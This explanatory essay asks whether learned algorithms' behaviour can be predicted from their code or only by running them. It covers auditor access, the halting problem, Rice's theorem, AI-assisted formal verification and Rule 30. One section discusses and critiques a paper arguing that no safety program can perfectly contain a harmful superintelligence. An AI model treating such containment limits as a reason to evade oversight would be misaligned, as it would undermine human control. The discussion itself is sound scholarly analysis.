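# Can a learned algorithm's behaviour be predicted from its code, or must auditors run it?

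## What it means to predict an algorithm from its code

An algorithm is a definite series of steps that turns an input into an output, and a program is an algorithm in a form that a computer can carry out. For most of the history of computing, people wrote the rules that programs followed, such as refusing a loan to anyone who earned less than a set amount. In machine learning, a programmer instead writes a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until they fit a body of examples, and the adjusted numbers then determine which applicants get a loan. Auditors, who check such systems against a law, a standard or the maker's own claims, have to decide what to examine.

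Many researchers and lawyers hold that nobody can, in general, work out a program's outputs from its source code (the text that its programmers wrote), so auditors must run the deployed model on inputs and record the results. If that is right, a law that makes companies disclose source code achieves little, and auditors need the right to send queries. Companies also have a stake in the answer. In 2021 Google, lobbying the European Union on a draft of its AI Act, asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this claim unsubstantiated in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The debate over access continues. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines audits of the leading AI developers as resting on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and *Audits Need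 Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) raises the question of quantity in its title.

### Training code, weights and the deployed system

An algorithm's "code" can mean different things. The *training code* is the human-written program that produces a learned model from data. It specifies the kind of model, how error is measured and how to reduce it, but does not contain the decision rule the model ends up with. That rule is in the *weights*, the numbers set during training. The weights and the architecture (how the network's units are arranged and connected) together determine what the model computes. The *deployed system* is the model and everything around it in use: prompts, input and output filters, data feeds, software tools and users.

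Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, examine what an auditor can learn from each kind of material. Reading about the training procedure can expose a bad design decision early. Their example is Facebook's News Feed. Around 2017, one of the formulas its ranking algorithm optimised gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider who had read the formula in 2017 could at least have asked the company to justify it.

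That outsider still could not have worked out what any particular feed would contain. One training procedure can yield many models, which differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness depending on the data and the starting values of the weights. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Because of it, an auditor who has only the training data, or only the architecture, cannot predict the model's behaviour either. Access to the trained model avoids this problem, so Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need at least the ability to query it. They add that auditors cannot learn the developers' reasoning from a trained model, which matters wherever intent is legally relevant.

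An auditor who has the weights may still lack other information that determines how the deployed system behaves. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, gives the example of programs that draw random samples. These have long used the time of day as a starting value, so the same code produces different output in the afternoon than in the morning. The article also describes "online" learning systems, which update their rule after every decision, so any rule the operator discloses is out of date before anyone can analyse it.

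*Static analysis* means drawing conclusions about a program from its text or weights without running it. *Testing* means running the program on chosen inputs and recording what it does. An auditor with *black-box access* can only send inputs and see outputs. With *white-box access*, the auditor can also inspect the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate values a network computes on the way to its output. Older literature on software uses "white-box" for a tester who can see the source code. Casper and colleagues instead classify source code as "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation and training data. That classification suits a learned model, because its training code alone doesn't give an auditor the weights or activations.

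### One input, the average input and every input

"Predicting the output" is also ambiguous. An applicant may want to know the output for one input, such as whether the system will refuse their application. If the model involves no randomness, a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) gives the answer, and reading the weights would be a slow way to learn the same thing.

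A regulator is more likely to want an average or a rate, such as the share of applicants from one district whom the system refuses. The usual method is *sampling*, or running the model on randomly drawn inputs. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so 10,000 runs estimate a refusal rate near 50% to within about one percentage point. The estimate holds only for the population that the tester sampled.

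A safety engineer may instead ask whether any input at all produces a forbidden output. Testing can show that such an input exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. After 10,000 clean runs on random inputs, the standard statistical bound still allows a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, and an adversary does not choose inputs at random. Testing every input is infeasible for all but the smallest programs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take about 10^1888 different values. Ruling out forbidden outputs in larger programs requires *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that the program or network meets a stated property on every input in a stated range. Such a proof starts from the program's text or the network's weights. Running the model is therefore more useful for predicting its behaviour on a single input than for guaranteeing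 its behaviour on all of them.

### A network small enough to read

A very small network makes these distinctions concrete. It takes two numbers and computes

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), a function that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The example comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The network has two internal units. Every weight on the inputs is 1, the units add constants of 0 and −1, and the output weights are 1 and −2. On bits, it gives these results:

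| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive-or.

Filling in the table by hand is a slow way of running the network. A prediction from the weights must either reach a conclusion about inputs that nobody has run or take less work than running the network. Some processes may allow no such saving, a property known as computational irreducibility. This network does allow a prediction from its weights, because the inputs enter the formula only through their sum, s. When s is below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. When s is between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on and the output is s. When s is above 1, both units are on and the output is s − 2(s − 1), or 2 − s. The function is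 a tent with its peak at s = 1, so on bits the network computes exclusive-or.

The same reading shows that no pair of numbers, however large, gives an output above 1. There is no lower limit. The input (3, 1) gives 4 − 6 = −2, but a tester who tried only the four pairs of bits would never see a negative output. The average output can't be read from the weights alone, because it also depends on how often each input occurs. If the two bits are independent and each is 1 half the time, the average is 0.5. If each is instead 1 nine times in ten, the average for the same network is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

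Reading the code can also make testing far more efficient. Kroll and colleagues point out that if static analysis shows that a program behaves identically over a class of inputs, one test covers the class. In this network, all pairs with the same sum form such a class. The function is also straight between its corners, so three runs, at sums of 0, 1 and 2, fix its value for every pair of real numbers. No number of black-box runs could do that, because the tester would not know where the corners were or how many there were.

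The training code for this network would specify two units, the ReLU function, a squared-error measure and a loop that adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It would not mention exclusive-or, because the correct answers for the four pairs are in the data. With different answers, the same code could produce a network for "or" (output weights 1 and −1) or for "and" (output weights 0 and 1).

Even together, the code and the data don't fully determine how the trained network behaves. The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) has the same architecture as the tent-shaped network and also gives exclusive-or on all four pairs of bits, so it fits the training data perfectly. But on the input (½, ½) it outputs 0, while the tent-shaped network outputs 1. Many solutions fit the data perfectly, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting weights. Someone who also had those weights could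 repeat the training and obtain the exact network, but that would require a longer computation than running the network itself.

The example is easier to read because its weights are whole numbers. According to the textbook, training would not usually produce such clean values. It might instead find something like 0.5·ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) − 0.667·ReLU(3x₁ + 3x₂ − 3), which is the same function to within rounding but takes a moment to recognise. With billions of weights, nobody could recognise the function by eye. The rule is still in the weights, but how much of it anyone can extract depends on method and effort.

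### Two statements of the claim

In the best-known statement in the legal literature, Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision process is fair.

Reading source code is often not enough to predict what software will do, and even experts struggle with it. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, is one example. It came from a common programming error that passed an open-source review and went unnoticed for two years, although anyone could read the code. The best commercial tools for finding that class of error also missed it. Machine learning adds a different and more serious problem, because the source code shows the learning method but not the rule that the method drew from the data, as the two-unit network illustrates.

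Disclosure is often unnecessary because an organisation can prove things about a program while keeping it secret. For example, an agency could publish a cryptographic commitment to its decision rule, which works like a sealed envelope, and later show that it had not changed the rule.

Kroll and colleagues are nearly as critical of testing a program as of reading its code, because tests cover a finite number of inputs and leave an observer uncertain about all the others. If two similar applicants get different results, a black-box tester cannot tell whether the program contains a special case for one of them, puts them in different categories, or applies a rule that is very sensitive to small changes. They rank black-box evaluation as the least powerful of the available methods. They also appeal to undecidability, the fact that for some yes-or-no questions no single procedure answers correctly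 for every program. They propose designing systems from the start so that people can prove the properties that matter.

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), a review in *Nature*, proposes studying AI systems much as biologists study animals. It argues that source code or model structure, even when available, can provide "insufficient predictive power" over the output. One reason is that simple code can specify and train a model that is hard to interpret, even for the people who made it. Another is that companies keep the code, structure and training data of the most widely used algorithms secret. The review adds that systems can behave in new ways when they interact with the world and one another, and that an algorithm may itself be changing the environment it operates in.

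Of these reasons, secrecy is a commercial and legal obstacle, and it disappears when a court or regulator orders the company to open its files. Interaction is a serious obstacle, but it concerns the deployed system and would remain even if all the code were public and easy to follow. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, Rahwan gives the example of a simple program that only retweets things. Anyone could read its rules, but its effects on a social network would still be hard to foresee. Only complexity concerns the weights themselves, and the authors are cautious about it, noting that interpretability research has made some progress.

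For behaviour that is impossible to predict with precision, the article cites a 2013 study of trading algorithms that interact faster than humans can react. For solutions too long to decipher, it cites the 1977 proof that four colours suffice for any flat map. Neither work concerns computational irreducibility, and neither shows that someone who has a model's weights cannot predict its outputs. Kroll and colleagues mention the four-colour theorem as a success for proof-checking software, which has since verified it, so the example also shows that a machine can check a text too long for a person to follow.

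Rahwan and Cebrian went further in a *Nautilus* essay for general readers, *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*. They cite Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, founders of the theory of computation, to argue that it is impossible in principle to ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. The passage in *Nature* does not make that claim. The essay also compares certifying an AI system from its source code to certifying a person's goodness from a brain scan. The comparison fits training code fairly well but weights rather poorly, because weights give the examiner a complete and exact copy of the model to take apart and rerun at will, and no scan does that for a brain.

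### Kroll's objection to "inscrutable" algorithms

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues against calling algorithms black boxes, describing them instead as "fundamentally understandable pieces of technology". Somebody built each system for a purpose, chose its goals and decided that it was good enough to use. People can therefore understand it through its design, as well as through its inputs, outputs and consequences. Kroll argues that calling a system inscrutable excuses the people who made those choices, and that deploying a system they had no means of checking is malpractice.

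This is a persuasive argument about responsibility, but it only partly answers the question of prediction, because someone can know exactly why a bank built a model without knowing which applicants it will refuse. Kroll concedes that software analysis has fundamental limits and that learned models are generally difficult to understand as mechanisms. He puts more weight on validation and experiment than on explanations of how a system works, so in practice he also wants systems to be run.

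One of Kroll's examples nevertheless shows how much a reader can sometimes deduce from a design requirement. COMPAS is a risk-scoring tool that American courts use in bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica examined its scores and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll notes that this gap follows mathematically from the difference in arrest rates between the groups and the designers' requirement that a score mean the same level of risk for everyone.

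The deduction is short. In a given group, let p be the share of people whom the police later re-arrest, v the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, and t the share of re-arrested people whom the tool had rated high-risk. The correct high-risk ratings then make up tp of the group, and the mistaken ones tp(1 − v)/v. Dividing the mistaken ratings by the share of people who stay out of trouble, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate:

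t · (1 − v)/v · p/(1 − p).

The design requirement holds v equal across groups. If t is also equal, the group with the higher p must have the higher false-positive rate. With made-up values of 0.6 for both v and t, a group with p = 0.5 has a false-positive rate of 40 per cent, and a group with p = 0.35 has a rate of about 22 per cent. Anyone can work this out without running the tool or seeing its code or weights. Even so, by Kroll's account, nobody noticed the problem until an audit of the outputs.

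## A short hash program, the halting problem and Rice's theorem

By February 2007, Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who later co-wrote *Accountable Algorithms*, had posted a three-line program on the blog Freedom to Tinker. The program can print only the word "Drat". Felten wrote that there was "no practical way to tell" whether any input would make it print that, and that he himself didn't know.

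Felten's program relies on a hash function, which scrambles an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen string except by trying one input after another. The program hashes whatever the user types, keeps the first nine bytes of the result and hashes those again. It prints "Drat" if the second result begins with the ten characters "abcdefghij", and otherwise prints nothing.

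Users can type infinitely many inputs, but only nine bytes, or 72 bits, reach the second hash, so it has at most 2^72 cases, about 4.7 × 10^21. The ten target characters amount to 80 bits, so if the hash behaves like a random function, each case has a 1 in 2^80 chance of matching them. The expected number of matches is 2^72/2^80, or 1/256. There is therefore about a 0.4 per cent chance that some input makes the program print its word.

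To know for certain, someone would have to hash all 2^72 values. One machine doing a billion hashes a second would need about 150,000 years. A hundred thousand machines, each ten times as fast, would finish in under two months, so the obstacle is computing power. Sampling a trillion values without seeing a "Drat" would cover about one in five billion of the cases and barely change the odds.

Reading the program reveals much more than running it does, though it doesn't settle the question either. A reader learns from the code which word to look for, how many cases there are and what the odds are, while a black-box tester would see only a program that never prints anything.

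Felten expected readers to object that the word "Drat" in the code at least shows what the programmer wanted, so he offered a variant without it. If the second hash begins with "abcdef", the variant prints some of the characters that follow. A reader can tell that this program will never print "Drat", although Felten wrote that nobody could. The instruction, h[6:9], selects three characters in Python, and "Drat" has four. (Felten presumably meant h[6:10], which would bring back the 1 in 256.) A tester would need about 2^48 runs, or 280 trillion, to see the variant print anything. The slip supports both sides of the debate, because careful reading quickly settles the question but an expert misread three lines he had just written.

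Felten was responding to a bill, reportedly from Senator Sam Brownback, that would have required people who rate video games to play them in full first. Playing a game is a way of running it, so Felten was arguing against expecting any method to give complete knowledge of a program, and his example gives no special support to testing.

Others soon tied Felten's program to a much stronger result by Alan Turing. *Why Understanding Programs is Hard* (brainwagon, 2007) used Turing's work to conclude that no law could require anyone to evaluate a program's complete behaviour, and an addendum restated the mathematics more carefully. But Turing's result concerns questions that no search can be sure of answering, while Felten's question has a finite number of cases, so a long enough search would answer it.

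### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and an input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. A program still running after a year might stop a minute later or never. In the 1930s Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure gives the right answer for every program and every input.

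The proof assumes that such a procedure exists and derives a contradiction. Suppose someone has written a program H that takes the text of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly answers "stops" or "runs for ever". H may use any method, including running p for a while. Now write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program p and does the following:

1. Use H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text.
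2. If the answer is "stops", loop for ever.
3. If the answer is "runs for ever", stop.

D can take its own text as input. If H then outputs "stops", D loops for ever. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. Both possible outputs are wrong, so H cannot exist.

### Rice's theorem

An auditor rarely needs to know whether a loan program will run for ever, but in 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about halting to almost everything an auditor might ask. His theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

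The proof connects the new question to the halting problem. Suppose an auditor has a tool that can tell whether any given loan program approves at least one applicant. The auditor wants to know whether an unrelated program p stops on an input x, so they write a loan program Q that runs p on x, ignores the result, and then approves the applicant. Q approves everyone if p stops and no one if p runs forever. The auditor could therefore use the tool on Q to solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such tool exists.

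The same construction works for any other property of this kind. A program that never finishes either has the property or lacks it, and the second step of Q must be a program of the opposite kind. The tool's verdict again shows whether Q reaches that step. Therefore, no general method can tell whether two programs behave identically, which an auditor would like to know when a company replaces one version of its software with another.

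Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "postcode", or questions with a time limit. Anyone can find out whether a program approves a given applicant within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems are about methods that must work for every program, so they do not make any particular program unpredictable. A person can work out the complete behaviour of the two-unit network that computes exclusive-or, and can tell that Felten's variant never outputs "Drat". For any fixed set of consistent axioms, some programs run for ever but can't be proved to do so from those axioms. Neither theorem implies that the program an auditor is examining is one of these.

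Software developers get round the theorems by not trying to cover every program. A checking tool can answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", or it can reject every program it cannot prove safe, including some harmless ones. Many programming languages already work this way. Kroll and colleagues cite type systems, rules that stop a program from adding the number 42 to the text "Hello, World!". They also note that some languages make the mistake behind Heartbleed impossible. Programmers often avoid those languages for the sake of speed.

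Undecidability is no reason to prefer running a program to reading it, because Rice's theorem limits both. The proof reaches the same contradiction whether its imaginary tool reads the program, runs it or does both. Kroll and colleagues make explicit that testing doesn't escape the theorem. Even by running programs, nobody can ensure their properties for all algorithms, which answers the *Nautilus* essay in which Rahwan and Cebrian cited Turing and Church to argue that nobody can ensure an algorithm's properties without running it. Running a program can reveal a forbidden output, but it can't rule one out when the supply of inputs is endless. A proof sometimes can.

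The theorems also assume that programs have unlimited memory. A machine with fixed memory has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could run it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would mean that it would loop forever. This makes the halting question decidable for such a machine, but the method is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states.

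This matters for learned models because an ordinary neural network is much simpler than a general program. With fixed weights, a forward pass always halts after a fixed number of steps. If the inputs have limited precision, as they do on any real computer, there are finitely many of them. Every yes-or-no question about which outputs the network gives for which inputs is then decidable by running the network on every input. For the small greyscale images described earlier, that would take about 10^1888 runs, so the question is intractable if trying every input is the only method.

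The difference matters because someone may find a shortcut for an intractable question. There was one for the tiny exclusive-or network, and researchers later found one for an aircraft collision-avoidance network. A language model that produces text up to a maximum length is also finite. A deployed system that can store files and then write and run new programs is harder, because its auditor faces something close to the general problem.

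### Undecidability as an argument against transparency laws

Deven Desai, a law professor, and Kroll brought these results into the debate on transparency law in a 2017 article, *Trust but Verify*. Desai's slides, *Algorithms and The Law*, lay out the steps in an easy-to-follow way, starting with what it means for an algorithm to be correct. A sorting program that crashes whenever a number appears twice never returns a wrong answer, but it is not a correct sorting program. We can call it incorrect only if someone has specified what it should do with duplicates. Likewise, a legislature that forbids an algorithm to "discriminate" must define that precisely before a computer scientist can check whether the algorithm complies.

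Desai then supposes that the legislature has done so and that the auditor has the complete system. Desai treats each act of unlawful discrimination as a kind of crash. Because no software-checking tool can detect all possible crashes in all programs, Desai concludes that testing an algorithm to show that it doesn't discriminate is unworkable.

The argument about specifications is good, but this last conclusion doesn't follow. A regulator investigating one lender needs an answer about one program, and the impossibility applies to tools that must handle every program. Discrimination is also often a matter of refusal rates, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an auditor from estimating these by sampling, as long as the program finishes every decision.

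Desai adds that the theorem is "not a free pass" for companies. If developers start with analysable programs, computer science can offer a complete guarantee that something is true of them under certain circumstances. A company could also use cryptography to prove that its log of past decisions matches what happened and that it applied the same policy to everyone. Kroll and colleagues propose much the same remedy, and it is a sound reply to anyone who thinks undecidability makes regulation pointless. It is less useful for systems that already exist. Desai lists search engines, spam filters, advertising and social media feeds among these, along with systems that change over time, and leaves open what to do about them.

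### Undecidability as an argument about superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian, Rahwan and colleagues applied the same mathematics to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version in 2021. They asked whether a safety program could examine any AI program R and its input D, and block R exactly when running it on D would harm people.

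Their proof is a short reduction. For any program T and input I, they build a program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T halts on I. A perfect harm detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. They add that, by Rice's theorem, nobody could reliably recognise a superintelligence either.

The proof is valid, but it depends heavily on its definition of containment, which requires the safety program to stop every harmful program and let every harmless one through. Without the second requirement, the problem is easy to solve, since a gate could admit only programs that come with a proof of safety, though it would also turn away some harmless and useful ones. How much usefulness people would lose is a serious question, but it falls outside computability theory. It is also decidable in principle whether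 a program will take a harmful action within a fixed number of steps, provided that someone can specify the input and what counts as harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that a designer could choose a checkable program. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those for scheduling trains, but argue that it can't help with a superintelligence, because its programmers would use a general-purpose language and its input would be the state of the world. The point about the language is weak, because people do write checkable programs in general-purpose languages, and the best-known verified operating-system kernel is in C. The point about the world is better, since nobody has a precise description of everything that might reach such a system or of everything that would count as harm. But that is a problem of specification, which would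 remain even if the halting problem had a solution.

They also write that a harm detector must simulate the program it is judging. This is the paper's most relevant claim about whether auditors can read code or must run it, but the proof doesn't establish it. A detector that worked on many programs but not all could reason from their text, just as a reader can tell that a program won't print anything because it contains no instruction to print.

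"Busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, show how hard such questions are in practice. The record-holder with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every remaining five-state case and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem is still undecidable and six states are far harder than five.

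### How far proofs about real software now reach

For a long time, the main objection to formal verification was its cost. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do) with about 8,700 lines of C. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe its verification as a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Few companies would pay for that much work on ordinary software.

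Language models have reduced the work of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs was one of the best uses for them, because invented nonsense does no damage. A small, trustworthy program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) followed ten months later. Researchers working with a company called Theorem had Anthropic's model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. All of them were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running programs on many automatically generated inputs. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the proofs cover 239 of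 the small test programs that feed inputs to these libraries. The proofs establish that each test program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

The project allows an unusually direct comparison between running code and reading it, because both methods were used on the same programs to look for the same failures. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. In the process, it found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a flaw in the libexpat library that let certain inputs overflow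 a region of memory.

The result also weakens a claim by Kroll and colleagues, who wrote in 2017 that observers can never be certain a system has a desired property unless its makers designed it to guarantee that property. The programmers who wrote these libraries did not have such proofs in mind. Claude had to repair some of the libraries first, and never crashing is a much simpler property than treating applicants fairly. Still, proof after the fact is possible for far more software than it seemed in 2017.

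Claude analysed compiled code, the machine instructions that a processor carries out, rather than the source code that programmers write. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives two reasons for doing this. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may have bugs of its own, and a proof about the instructions doesn't depend on it. The same method also works whatever language the programmer used. For an auditor, another advantage is that the compiled program is closer to what the company actually runs. In November 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions, with over three million lines of proof. The proof covers a small program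 for one-to-one messaging, not the whole of Signal's code library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

Every such proof depends on a mathematical model of the machine and on a statement of what the program should do. If either is wrong, the proof can be valid and still mislead. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the verified properties instead of speaking of "formally verified software", and notes that even famous verified systems have had bugs.

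Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, describe how a specification can go wrong without anyone noticing. Researchers asked an AI tool to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A proof checker would accept the proof because its logic is sound, and only someone who read the formal statement would see the problem.

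For learned models, the choice of what to prove matters even more. The software that runs a neural network treats the weights as data, so a proof that the software never crashes and multiplies its numbers correctly would not show which applicants the network refuses. A proof about the refusals would have to take the weights into account, and someone would first have to define an unfair refusal mathematically.

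## Rule 30 and the argument from computational irreducibility

Rice's theorem concerns questions that no single procedure can answer for every program. A more modest argument for running programs is that even when a procedure can find the answer, it may take as long as running the program. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, has argued since the early 1980s that this is true of most programs whose behaviour isn't obviously simple. His favourite example, Rule 30, can be written in one line.

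Rule 30 is a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. Each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and its next value depends on itself and its two neighbours:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right).

OR gives 1 if at least one of its two bits is 1. XOR, the exclusive-or from the two-unit network, gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The rule is numbered 30 because its outputs for the eight possible neighbourhoods, listed from 111 down to 000, are 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

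Suppose the first row has a single 1 and 0s everywhere else. The cell to the left of the 1 becomes 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1, the cell itself becomes 0 XOR (1 OR 0) = 1, and the cell to its right becomes 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1. The next row is therefore 111. The table shows the first five rows, without the surrounding 0s, beside those of Rule 90, a simpler automaton in which each new cell is left XOR right.

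| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |

Rule 90 produces a regular pattern of nested triangles. Rule 30 produces stripes on its left side, but its centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and continues to look random. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that no statistical test he has tried on this column found a significant departure from randomness. For many years his company's software used Rule 30 to generate random numbers.

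### The shortcut for Rule 90

XOR is addition with 1 + 1 = 0, so each row of Rule 90 comes from the one above by the same sums that build Pascal's triangle, keeping only whether each result is odd or even. On row n, the cell x places to the right of the centre is 0 if n + x is odd. If n + x is even, the cell is 1 exactly when the binomial coefficient C(n, (n + x)/2) is odd.

The nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas found a quick way to test whether C(n, k) is odd. It is odd if and only if, in binary, n has a 1 in every place where k has a 1. For the cell 40 places to the right of the centre on row 1,000, k is 520, or 512 + 8. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, it includes both 512 and 8, so the cell is 1. This test compares ten binary digits, whereas working down row by row would take about a million cell updates.

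The shortcut also works from an irregular first row. After 1,024 steps of Rule 90, each cell is the XOR of just two cells in the first row, those 1,024 places to its left and right. Rule 90 can produce a random-looking pattern from a random first row, but anyone can still compute a later row without running every step before it. Looking random is therefore poor evidence that a process has no shortcut. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) describes Wolfram's division of cellular automata into four classes and his claim that two of them have no predicting models. It gives Rule 90 as its example of one of those two classes.

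Rule 30 differs only slightly from Rule 150. If p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, Rule 150 makes the new cell 1 when p + q + r is odd, and Rule 30 does so when p + q + r + qr is odd. Wolfram notes that there is a complete algebraic theory for Rule 150. For instance, in the column next to its centre, the nth cell (counting the starting row as the first) is 1 if n ends in an odd number of zeros in binary, and 0 otherwise. Nobody has found anything comparable for Rule 30's centre column.

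### What is still open about Rule 30

Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* when predicting what it will do takes about as much computation as the system itself performs. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argued that such systems should be very common, in nature as well as in computers. He only suspects that Rule 30 is one of them.

In October 2019, Stephen Wolfram offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column. Does it ever settle into a repeating pattern? Do 0s and 1s occur equally often in the long run? Does finding the nth cell take at least on the order of n steps? In October 2026, the amateur research site Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler still listed all three as open.

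Running the rule has given strong hints about its long-term behaviour, but no finite run can settle the matter. The first billion cells never become periodic, and they contain 500,025,038 ones, an excess of 50,076 over the zeros. A billion tosses of a fair coin would produce an imbalance at least that large about one time in nine.

Only the question about the nth cell concerns irreducibility, and even a "yes" would establish less than Wolfram's general idea suggests. The direct method updates about n² cells, so a proof that at least n steps are necessary would still allow a much faster method. For the billionth cell, that could mean 10^9 steps instead of 10^18. Wolfram does not doubt that some method can take fewer than n² steps.

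Researchers have ruled out some kinds of shortcut. A machine with a handful of internal states can compute the Rule 150 formula by reading the binary digits of n from right to left. According to *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), any such machine for Rule 30's centre column needs at least 8,191 states. This makes a similarly simple formula for Rule 30 very unlikely, but a more sophisticated shortcut could still exist.

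### A rigorous definition

Wolfram's wording also leaves unclear what counts as a shortcut. A program could compute a slightly altered version of every row and correct the last one at the end. It would never produce the automaton's own intermediate rows, but it would save no work. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) set out to remove this ambiguity in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*.

Let T(n) be the time that the fastest row-by-row simulation takes to reach row n. Zwirn and Delahaye call an automaton irreducible if every program that can find row n, for every n, must first produce some data for each earlier row, in order. One fixed procedure must recover each row from its data in much less time than T(n)/n, the average time per row. For Rule 30, T(n) grows like n², so the time allowed for recovery grows more slowly than the length of the row. The data must therefore already be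 close to an explicit copy of the row.

They then prove that if an automaton is irreducible in this sense, no program can beat simulation by more than a constant factor. If one could, inserting the recovery procedure at every row would turn it into a row-by-row simulation with almost no extra computation. That simulation would be faster than the fastest one, which is a contradiction.

Zwirn and Delahaye do not prove that any particular process meets the definition. They list candidates, including Rule 30, the nth prime number and the powers of 2 in decimal digits. The powers of 2 do not belong on the list. Reaching 2^1,000,000 by doubling means writing out a million numbers that average about 150,000 digits. Repeated squaring gets there in about twenty multiplications, which is far less work with a fast multiplication method. By their own theorem, the powers of 2 are therefore reducible.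 Wolfram uses repeated squaring for the powers of 3, whose digits also make patterns that look complex. If experts can overlook a textbook shortcut, the lack of a known one for Rule 30 is weaker evidence of irreducibility than it seems.

### The time hierarchy theorem

Mathematicians have proved that some problems have no large shortcut. The *time hierarchy theorem* shows that computers with somewhat more time can solve problems that they can't solve with less. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps on inputs of length n, but no program can solve them in about n² steps (Zwirn and Delahaye).

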